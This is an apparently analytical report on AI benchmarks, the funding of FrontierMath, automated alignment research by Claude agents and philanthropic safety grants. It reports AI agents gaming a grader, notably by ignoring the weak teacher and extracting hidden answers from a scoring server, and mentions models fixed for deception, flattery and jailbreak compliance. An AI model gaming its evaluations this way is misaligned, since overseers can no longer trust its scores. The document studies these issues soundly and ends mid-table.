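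This repair had a real safety purpose, because a test that underestimates dangerous capabilities gives false reassurance. It also made it easier for developers to tell whether a model had failed or the task was broken, and gave them a better template for training tasks, since a model learns nothing from an impossible task.

By February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), companies routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores when they released leading models, and the best score had reached 80.9%. OpenAI then stopped using the test and advised others to do the same. It had examined 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole set, which left little room for genuine improvement. Every leading model it checked could also recall some of the original repairs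 or task descriptions, which had been on the public internet for years. Part of the late rise in scores therefore came from memorised answers rather than better programming.

OpenAI's researchers built two more tests in response to the fear that AI would speed up its own development. *MLE-bench*, from October 2024, tests agents on 75 past machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle and compares their results with those of the human entrants. At first, the best system won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests. *PaperBench*, from April 2025, tests agents on reproducing 20 research papers from scratch and divides the work into 8,316 requirements that a grader can check one by one. The best agent at the time scored 21.0%.

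OpenAI published the code for both, and others soon began trying to raise their scores on MLE-bench. In 2025, for example, researchers at Meta who wanted to build a better research agent raised the medal rate on a smaller version of the test from 39.6% to 47.7% by improving how their agent searched for solutions. OpenAI has mostly reported the two tests in its safety documents, and neither is among the scores it published when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Of the three tests, only SWE-bench Verified clearly became a standard measure of product progress.

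A test for dangerous capabilities can also serve as advertising from the start. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, alongside the model's results in mathematics and abstract reasoning. Further down, the company says the model has reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. Publishing the score informs the public about the danger, but it also promotes a high score to customers and competitors as desirable.

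### Who paid for FrontierMath?

FrontierMath caused more anger than any of the other tests, because many of the people who wrote its problems did not know who was paying for it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, launched it in November 2024 as a set of original mathematics problems, many close to research level, with definite answers that a program can check. The best models solved about 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, and on the same day the benchmark's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time.

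The arrangement became widely known in January 2025 through a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch soon published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for an earlier pilot.

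More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, for roughly $300 to $1,000 a problem. Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them in online editors, and many took this to mean that no AI company would see them. Some still did not know about OpenAI's involvement when the company announced o3. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, apologised in the comments under the post. He said the contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have insisted on being open with its contributors. Epoch had told some of them that an AI laboratory was involved, without saying which one, but many had heard nothing about a corporate sponsor. It later added that the contract had always allowed it to tell all of them that a laboratory was involved.

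Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Several commenters wanted the promise in writing. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, because outsiders could hardly check it and people sometimes train on data without noticing. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. The LessWrong writer found this plausible for o3, because OpenAI had received the problems only a few months before.

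The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems still in preparation. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. This does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because its announced score came from a different version of the model, run with more computing power on an earlier set of problems.

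Epoch had presented FrontierMath as a way to measure what AI can do, and the public account of the contract doesn't describe it as safety work. Some contributors still seem to have taken part because they thought they were helping to build a warning system. They had reason to feel misled whether or not the benchmark sped up AI progress.

### Did OpenAI's access speed up mathematical AI?

The critics' main fear was that OpenAI would use the problems to steer its research. One argued in the LessWrong discussion that difficult, high-quality tests are much scarcer than training data. A company with its own copy of a test can run it on many small experimental models and keep whatever raises the score, rather than just learning how well each finished model does.

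FrontierMath was too hard at the start for this argument to apply, though the argument is sound in general. A model that solves 2% of 300 problems gets about six right, and chance alone can easily change that by two or three. Small experimental models would have scored even lower, so the test could hardly have shown which of them was better. It became more useful for guiding development as scores rose.

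In 2025 Epoch added an even harder part, Tier 4, with 50 problems. OpenAI again paid, and got exclusive access to 28 of them and their solutions. Epoch kept 20 back and made two public. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI held and 10 of the 20 it had not seen. If OpenAI had trained on its own set, the model should have done better on that set. But the comparison does not rule out steering, because a better training method found with the help of the 28 problems would also improve the model on the other 20.

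Companies without access to the problems caught up quickly, so exclusive access was not necessary for rapid progress. Epoch entered the problems into a Google system itself so that the developers never saw them, and *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports 23 correct answers out of 48, a record at the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 88% later that year, compared with about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

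GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6%, missing one of the 41 private problems left in Tier 4. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. Both scores are for a corrected version of the test. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* had cautiously allowed for errors in 10% of problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a later review found errors in 42% of the whole benchmark, and in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Early scores therefore probably understated what models could do.

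Epoch has moved on to unsolved problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 open problems and asked five AI systems to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. That result may already be out of date. In October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. According to He, some of their claims were wrong, but others were worthy of a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics.

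A famous public test could still lead every company to work harder on mathematics. Differences in the companies' strengths are a faint sign of such an effect. Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that in September 2026 OpenAI's Astra was stronger in mathematics than in software engineering, while the reverse had long been true of Anthropic's models. OpenAI may have improved faster in mathematics because it had commissioned a mathematics test, but it may equally have commissioned the test because it already cared about mathematics. OpenAI could help answer this by disclosing how often it ran FrontierMath on unfinished models and which decisions depended on the results.

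In early 2023, ARC Evals, the safety group now called METR, tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself to new computers. OpenAI described the test when it released the model, and AutoGPT, a popular program that set GPT-4 to work on long tasks by itself, appeared the same month. Some people in AI safety think OpenAI's description may have inspired AutoGPT. But developers were already building such programs, so the test probably brought them forward by a few weeks at most.

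### The market in training environments

In April 2025 Besiroglu founded Mechanize with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who were also from Epoch. The company announced that it would build work environments, benchmarks and training data to automate the whole economy. Friedman was again among the investors. Its early products were environments for training AI to program. Its founders have argued that such automation will happen regardless of what any one group does, and that its benefits will be enormous.

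Some safety researchers saw the new company, Mechanize, as confirmation that Epoch had been feeding capability research. That overstates the evidence, since Epoch's published work is equally available to regulators and critics of AI. But Mechanize's founders learned to build difficult tasks with reliable graders at Epoch, a nonprofit that depended mostly on donors worried about AI, and their business sells that skill to AI developers. Funders of benchmarks should expect some of this transfer of skills. Mechanize does not describe its work as safety work, so this isn't safetywashing.

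Demand for these environments has grown quickly. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. With so much money available for tasks with automatic graders, a test of a few hundred problems adds little to the supply and contributes more by showing which kinds of task are worth building.

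Some organisations both measure AI and sell products that improve it. Scale AI sells training data and environments to AI companies, and it also created SWE-bench Pro, the test that OpenAI recommended to replace SWE-bench Verified. Such a company profits when models do badly on its test and their developers buy more training material. It may still run the test honestly, but readers of its scores should know what else it sells.

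Epoch has a much smaller conflict of this kind. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* offers companies paid access to the programs that check answers to its unsolved problems, and the fees help fund more problems. Epoch promises to sell to everyone on the same terms and to give nobody exclusive access. It launched with only 14 problems, and no model could solve any of them, so the checkers were of little use for training. But the fees give Epoch a reason to please the companies whose models it measures.

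### Is outside testing worth it?

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, is the best-known recent attack on AI testing. It argues that groups such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute do harm by making AI development look supervised. Acceleration is not its main concern. The post's writer advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. According to the post, a test matters only if a bad result has consequences, and no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to block or delay a model. The post also argues that evaluators take up money and people that could have gone into campaigning for binding laws.

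The writer also thinks that the evaluators reverse the burden of proof. Companies carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous, when they should have to show that their research will not cause a catastrophe. The evaluators are also not independent, because AI companies decide who gets access to a model and on what terms, and many evaluators have worked for these companies or will do so later. Insiders told the writer that they could not criticise a company publicly without losing access.

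The post describes evaluators as using charitable and public money to do the companies' testing for free, which is relevant to the worry about acceleration. If nobody has to act on the results, the developer may benefit most.

Several commenters replied that regulations do exist, naming the European Union's AI Act, whose code of practice calls for outside evaluation of the most serious risks, and state laws in California, New York and Texas. These laws are a good answer to the claim that testing has no legal role, though they fall well short of the ban on dangerous models that the writer wants. Another reply was that lawmakers find it easier to require a test that already exists. One commenter compared the situation with American drug regulation, where it took decades of weaker rules and a public scandal before manufacturers had to prove that their products were safe and worked.

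On independence, the defenders said that people in a small field will always move between companies and evaluators, as they do in financial regulation, and that critics should judge evaluators by what they do, not whom they know. They took the fear of losing access more seriously. Another commenter added an argument against testing that the post had missed, which was that reassuring someone that a model cannot yet cause a catastrophe, even if accurate, can leave that person complacent about the next model.

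Tests have influenced releases since the post appeared. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its skill at finding software flaws. After tests showed how well Astra could write working exploits, OpenAI released it in a form that refuses to write them. Both companies chose their own response, so the post's point that evaluators cannot compel one still holds.

Another argument for public testing is that companies would test their models without it. OpenAI's results for Astra include its own private tests of design, data analysis and database work, and a company that sells these abilities has good reason to measure them. If outside evaluators stopped, developers would still have targets, while governments and the public would know less. One participant in the FrontierMath discussion accepted that the benchmark might bring dangerous AI somewhat closer but still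 thought it worthwhile, because it let the world see what was coming. The critic who feared steering disagreed, partly because Epoch said so little about the risks that the information might not lead anyone to act.

Evaluators can keep most of the public benefit while giving developers less help. They can hold all the problems and answers themselves, as Epoch did for the Google system, and grade finished models but not experimental ones. The problems could still leak, because they pass through the developer's computers whenever its model answers them, although some companies offer services that keep no record. Secrecy also slows the correction of errors. Few people could read FrontierMath's problems, and Epoch took about 19 months to correct errors in two-fifths of them.

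## Is automating safety research different from automating AI research?

OpenAI built MLE-bench and PaperBench because it feared that AI would speed up AI development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all track AI's ability to do this as a risk in their safety policies. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic also count on this ability for safety, hoping that AI systems will do much of the alignment research that later, more powerful systems will need.

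### From alignment researcher to AI researcher

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) is an early proposal to build an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, who would then mostly review the results. OpenAI chose this approach because it knew of no method that would keep AI aligned however capable it became, and thought one would be very hard to find. It expected the system to be easier to align than a general intelligence because its abilities could be narrower. It also believed that judging alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it". It acknowledged that the weakest models able to help might already be dangerous if misaligned.

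In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, and promised the team a fifth of the company's computing power. OpenAI planned to run the system on a huge scale and use it to align superintelligence.

OpenAI's later targets were broader. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that in October 2025 Altman thought the company could have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the core of the company's research programme. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the first goal. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the company defines an intern as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher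 a few days.

OpenAI also reported 3.1 workdays of agent work for every human workday. eWeek explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure also doesn't measure how much of the work concerns safety. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

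### Who decides what it works on?

The owner of an AI that can do alignment research can also use it to make models more capable. A critic of OpenAI's plan raised this problem in late 2022, estimating that OpenAI had about 100 people working mainly on capabilities and 30 on alignment. An assistant that tripled everyone's output would keep that ratio the same but widen the gap between the two groups from the work of 70 people to the work of 210.

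The critic expected several pressures to push the balance further towards capabilities. A rival might be only a few months behind, and customers would want the new system for medicine or energy. The safety plan could itself become a reason to build stronger models. A well-meaning researcher whose assistant had doubled the pace of alignment research might argue that a slightly larger assistant would make it ten times as fast.

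Jan Leike, who co-wrote the plan, had acknowledged part of the problem that March. He observed that people doing alignment experiments spend most of their time doing much the same work as other machine-learning researchers. An AI might therefore already be automating machine learning in general by the time it could contribute much to alignment.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes designing and running experiments, conceptual research (which includes working out what to aim for and how to measure it), and directly making a particular system more aligned. Experiments overlap most with capability research. Automating them takes nearly the same abilities, so he sees little reason for safety-minded people to hurry it along. Conceptual research is less similar, and even the critic of OpenAI's plan thought it might require a different kind of thinking,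 in which case someone might build an assistant that was better at alignment than at capabilities.

### Claude as a safety researcher

Anthropic published two experiments in 2026 in which Claude models did safety research. Both came at least partly from its Fellows programme. In the first, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. The weak teacher stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The score was the "performance gap recovered",

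PGR = (s − w) / (c − w),

where w is the teacher's accuracy, s is the accuracy of the student it has taught, and c is the accuracy the student reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right and the student could reach 80%, a student that gets 75% right scores 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Each agent had its own workspace, a vague suggestion of where to start, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that scored its attempts. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

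The 0.97 probably overstates how well the methods work, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts and so tune their methods to the test. Performance on new tasks is better evidence. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, where the human result was about half as high. But when the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, they found no clear improvement.

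The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one agent ignored the teacher and gave the most common answer after noticing that it was usually right. Some extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected.

Weak-to-strong supervision is intended for safety, but a method that trains a strong model well from poor labels is also useful wherever good labels are scarce. Critics of the Fellows programme had made a similar objection to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, and the researchers tuned a form of unsupervised elicitation as one of their comparison methods.

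The second experiment had a better safeguard against this problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known failures to fix, one at a time. These included deception, flattery and compliance with "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. An agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing a training method and waited for another model to approve its code. It then had about 30 minutes on one graphics chip to train a small open model. The score combined three to five safety benchmarks, and a method scored zero if even one of them did not improve. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly lowered the model's scores for general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

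The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods, and their proposals covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each team of agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. Anthropic publicised that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers. The human figure is an average, and Claude did only about 20% better than the best human proposal.

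The test of general abilities matters more here than the contest with people. The trained models became safer by these measures, their scores for knowledge and mathematics mostly held up, and all ten got somewhat worse at following instructions. So they look much like model B in Hendrycks and Mazeika's example, which was safer than model A without being more capable. The test could have missed a drop of about 11 percentage points, so the methods may have made the models less useful. But a hidden gain in capability is unlikely to explain the results.

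The system that produced these methods is much less specific to safety than the methods are. Wen and colleagues found that agents make more progress when they have varied starting points and no fixed workflow. Chen and colleagues found signs that a shared forum and a review of earlier research helped. A company could apply these findings to capability research by replacing the safety benchmarks with a programming test. AI companies would probably have learned these lessons anyway, so publishing them may have done little harm. Still, an automated researcher is not a safety technology just because it produces a good safety result.

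### Why the speed-ups may differ

Both experiments used problems that a program could score. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks with clear criteria for success "crisp" and the rest "fuzzy". Capability research is more often crisp, because a benchmark can show whether a change in training helped. Alignment researchers most want to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they cannot safely give it that chance. They rely instead on staged scenarios, experiments on weaker models and signals from inside the network, and must judge how much these reveal about the real situation.

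Other sciences have fuzzy questions too, but later experiments usually expose mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot depend on this, because a company that wrongly concludes a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the error. This could happen even if every AI researcher is trying to help.

Evidence from several tests is also hard to combine. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company runs five tests, each with a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, they fail together, and the chance is still one in five. Human researchers also make such mistakes, but copies of one AI model are more likely to share them because they have the same training. Training on human approval also removes the errors that reviewers notice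 and leaves those they don't, which weakens OpenAI's assumption that people can easily judge the research.

Anthropic suggests that if agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many subjects, it could use them to train later agents to judge fuzzy research. The evidence for such general methods is limited so far, given the failed attempt on Sonnet 4.

The contrast between the fields has limits. Capability researchers also make fuzzy decisions, such as which idea deserves an enormous training run, and a shortage of computing power could slow them down even if AI wrote all their code. Some alignment research is crisp, as the ten failures show. But Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days at a time, so each test of a remedy will take longer. For this reason, they think alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

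### How safety research can speed up and still fall behind

Suppose that AI can do 90% of the work in capability research and 60% of the work in safety research, and does its share ten times as fast as people. People do the rest at their old speed. These figures are invented. If AI takes over a share f of the work, the whole field speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/10),

which is 5.3 for capability research and 2.2 for safety research. The table shows how far each field gets in one year, measured in years of progress at the old pace.

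| Invented case | Capability | Safety | Position of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither field uses AI | 1.0 | 1.0 | Level |
| Both use AI | 5.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 years behind |
| Only capability research uses AI | 5.3 | 1.0 | 4.3 years behind |
| Only safety research uses AI | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 years ahead |
| Both use AI, and AI does its share of safety research instantly | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 years behind |

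If both fields use AI, safety research more than doubles its pace but still falls 3.1 years behind in the first year and 6.2 by the end of the second. The calculation assumes that a year of safety research is enough to deal with a year of capability progress, but nobody knows whether that is true. It also keeps the number of people fixed, although a company could hire more to do the work that AI cannot.

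The third case supports the usual reply to critics of automated safety research. Other people will use AI to build more capable systems whatever safety researchers do, so refusing the same tools would leave safety even further behind. Anthropic makes this argument when it says automation will let safety research keep pace. Like its argument for Project Glasswing, this is a better reason to use existing systems than to build stronger ones.

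The critic of OpenAI's plan wanted companies to use such systems mainly for alignment and to slow or stop capability research when necessary, even if that delayed progress by years. In the fourth case this works only because capability research goes no faster than before. If capability research also keeps using AI, unlimited AI labour for safety improves matters by just 0.3 years, because people still do 40% of the work at their old speed. A promise to reserve AI labour for safety therefore helps much more if it also limits what the company's AI does for capabilities. The critic doubted that companies would accept such a limit while rivals could overtake them, and one company's restraint would not slow the others.

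Reducing the share of safety research that only people can do would also help. If better measures of alignment cut that share from 40% to 10%, safety research would move as fast as capability research in this example. Cotton-Barratt therefore prioritizes specifying what automated experiments should measure. He thinks automating conceptual research is probably worthwhile, though somewhat risky because it could contribute to dangerous technologies.

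### What would justify the label?

A company that presents its automated researcher as safety work should be able to show that the system has helped safety research more than capability research. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies compare the two by testing AI on both kinds of research task, running controlled trials with and without AI, and surveying staff on different teams. Existing tests mostly cover software engineering, so researchers would first need more tasks from areas such as interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

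Surveys are the cheapest of these methods, but people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. Trials cost more but are more convincing. OpenAI could easily make its figure of 3.1 agent workdays more informative by reporting it separately for safety and capability teams.

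Chan and colleagues also propose tracking how much computing power goes to each stage of development, such as training, experiments and internal use of AI. To support a safety label, a company would have to break down the computing power at each stage by purpose as well. Companies would collect most of the data themselves, so an outside auditor could check the records. Even accurate figures could be dangerous, because a company that sees safety research keeping up may feel free to take more risks.

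Outsiders can already check part of Anthropic's work. The company released the code for both experiments, which mostly used open models, so other groups can repeat them and add safety tests that neither Anthropic nor its agents have seen. They cannot repeat its most ambitious test, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours aligning an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, because only Anthropic has that version. After Sonnet's work, the early version closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced these scores.

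Fuzzy research needs a different check because rerunning the code will not reveal a mistaken interpretation. An outside group could plant errors in automated safety studies and count how many of those errors experienced reviewers catch. If the reviewers missed most of them, companies would have little reason to rely on human review, as OpenAI proposed in 2022.

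## What do the records of safety funders show?

Safety researchers outside the large AI companies depend on a small number of philanthropists. These funders have to decide whether a project counts as safety work before they pay for it, and some publish their reasons. One of the largest funders is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its fullest account of a project that mixes safety and capability work is about OpenAI.

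### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and filed it under potential risks from advanced AI. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy then proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked, at $10 million a year for three years. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

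Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good, but its main reason for giving it was the partnership with OpenAI. It wrote that most of OpenAI's work at the time was advancing the state of the art in AI research. This was part of the attraction, because the foundation wanted to get close to one of the few organisations that employed top researchers and were trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It expected safety research to gain legitimacy and better careers if such an organisation took it up. It also reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

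Open Philanthropy did not discuss whether its money or endorsement might bring that AI closer. It planned to ask later whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether the two organisations still agreed about risk, and whether OpenAI was still among the leading research groups. Under the last of these questions, a lead in capabilities counted in the grant's favour. When considering renewal, Open Philanthropy also planned to ask whether OpenAI had become a positive force for reducing risk, and only under that question could such a lead count against the grant.

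The foundation also disclosed close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates for a partnership. The disclosed ties give readers reason to treat that judgement with caution, but readers can't tell how much caution is warranted because Open Philanthropy did not name the advisers it had relied on.

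### Was it a fair price?

Within weeks, Benjamin Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that the grant did harm whether or not OpenAI's research led towards superintelligence. If the research did lead there, OpenAI would be racing DeepMind, which might otherwise have had a comfortable lead and time to check its work. OpenAI would also help other competitors by publishing its research. If the research led nowhere near superintelligence, which Hoffman thought more likely, OpenAI would draw recruits, attention and Karnofsky's time away from people working directly on the problem. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four such organisations combined.

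Several commenters disagreed that it was a two-way race. Google Brain and the AI laboratories at Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all older than OpenAI, and one commenter thought DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, had done far more to start a race in Asia. Another argued that people take warnings about AI more seriously from an organisation that does excellent AI research. Hoffman acknowledged that he might have overrated DeepMind.

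His preferred scenario has proved inaccurate, since OpenAI's research led to much more general and powerful systems. His warning about a race has proved more accurate, given how Google responded to ChatGPT. But both points concern OpenAI's effects rather than the grant's. OpenAI had other large sources of money in 2017 and would very probably have carried on without the grant.

Karnofsky made the same distinction on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. He did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force, and thought the company that would have existed in its place would have cared less about the risks. He said the grant was largely a way to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, but he named no decision that the board seat had changed. His overall view of the grant is unclear, because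 in one sentence of the published transcript he denies both that it was among the better grants and that it was among the worse ones.

While Karnofsky was a director, from 2017 to 2021, OpenAI created a for-profit arm, took $1 billion from Microsoft and trained GPT-3. Board minutes or other directors' recollections could show whether he changed any of these decisions. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within days and Toner left the board. Directors evidently had real power, but not enough to prevail against the company's staff and investors.

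In a 2023 online discussion, a critic of the grant feared that it would be harmful if it had sped up the AI race by even 0.001%. A defender replied that making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would far outweigh the harm of a race 0.001% faster. Given those numbers, the defender is surely right, since 0.001% of ten years is about 53 minutes.

The defender did not believe the 0.001% figure, however. The defender thought the money had mattered little, but that safety-minded people who joined OpenAI had brought advanced AI closer by between six months and three years. The grant may have encouraged some of them by making OpenAI look respectable, though the defender thought most would have joined anyway. The critic guessed that a speed-up of 0.1%, or about four days in ten years, would outweigh 5% more attention to alignment, but admitted that a good argument could reverse this view. If the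 grant caused one-fiftieth of a six-month acceleration, it would reach the critic's 0.1% threshold.

Nobody has measured the 5% either. One participant thought the grant had proved worthwhile when OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to aligning superintelligence. Another pointed out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, which would be a tiny part of what it had in 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for that work in May 2024. Since neither the grant's benefits nor its harms have been measured, it could have been very good or very bad. The 2017 reasoning was still incomplete, because a funder worried about AI arriving too soon should at least have asked whether it was helping to speed that up.

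### The 2023 call for agent benchmarks

Six years later, in November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited researchers to build benchmarks for AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with many steps. Experts disagreed about whether such agents would soon outperform professionals at nearly everything, and existing tests were too easy to settle the matter. The foundation acknowledged a plausible argument that better benchmarks would speed up dangerous AI. It called the risk real but thought the benefits outweighed it.

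Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, had checked this judgement with others because she was worried about the unilateralist's curse. If any of several well-meaning groups can take a risky step alone, the most optimistic one will take it, even when most of the others are right to hold back. She told 47 experienced people in the field that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer, and asked whether it would still do more good than harm. Of the 30 who answered, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if everyone who did not reply had been opposed, 53% of those she asked would have been in favour.

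The survey is good evidence that Cotra was not acting against the wishes of her field, but weaker evidence that the call was beneficial, because she chose the respondents and they were also guessing. One respondent doubted that anyone had a workable plan for how to respond to bad test results. Another wanted to know how much training the money would pay for. Small amounts of fine-tuning seemed fine to them, but a $5 million run to train a frontier model on game environments did not.

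Open Philanthropy's call for proposals set three main criteria for tests of agents. A high score had to mean that an agent could do the real job (construct validity). The hardest tasks had to be consequential, taking a human expert at least a few hours. Scores also had to rise gradually as agents improved, for example through partial credit. The foundation refused proposals whose main aim was to build better agents. It also excluded tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests or have good values, because it wanted to know what agents could do when they did not refuse. The foundation therefore deliberately funded only measures of capability under this call.

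Some of these criteria also describe good training material. Partial credit lets a model learn even from a task it never completes, since some failures score higher than others. But Open Philanthropy was also willing to fund benchmarks that were expensive to run, needed human graders or had only ten or twenty tasks, all of which make a benchmark awkward for training. A project that met the criteria could therefore be very useful to developers or of little use, depending on how it was built.

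The next call, Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* from early 2025, was narrower. The foundation asked for tests of abilities that could lead to global catastrophe by a specific route. It preferred tests of the ability to attack computer systems over tests of general programming skill, and it wanted some tasks kept private. This probably reduces how much a test helps ordinary product development. But the abilities it listed also included AI research and development, and few abilities would do more to speed up a company's progress.

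Benchmarks from the 2023 call reached the officials they were meant to inform. British and American government institutes used two of them, Cybench and LAB-Bench, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Anthropic also reported Claude Sonnet 4.5's gains on Cybench, so a benchmark that governments used as a warning became a measure of progress for a developer.

### Eight grants

Funders write much less about most individual grants. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, pays for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, and its database has a short entry for each. These entries are sometimes inconsistent. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* describes its project as a test of "cybersecurity" in one line and of "cyberoffense" in another. Good Ventures' *University of Illinois Foundation*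 describes its grant more plainly, as funding for tests of how well agents hack.

Other grants from the call concern AI's ability to do research. Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark* covers a test of whether language models can evaluate, replicate and conduct scientific studies. Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)* covers a test of how far agents can accelerate AI research and development. The record includes no comment on whether the test itself might contribute to that acceleration.

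The table also includes a grant to Carnegie Mellon University from the same call, quoted in the forum discussion *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, and three grants from outside the call. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, described its support for a research assistant in *Ought, Inc* (2023). The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the grant to the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts of how AI will develop. Resolution, a new nonprofit that uses AI in alignment research, announced its grant in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

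| Recipient and year | Amount | Stated purpose | Is a capability effect acknowledged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Illinois, 2024 | $800,000 | Test how well agents hack | Only in the 2023 call |
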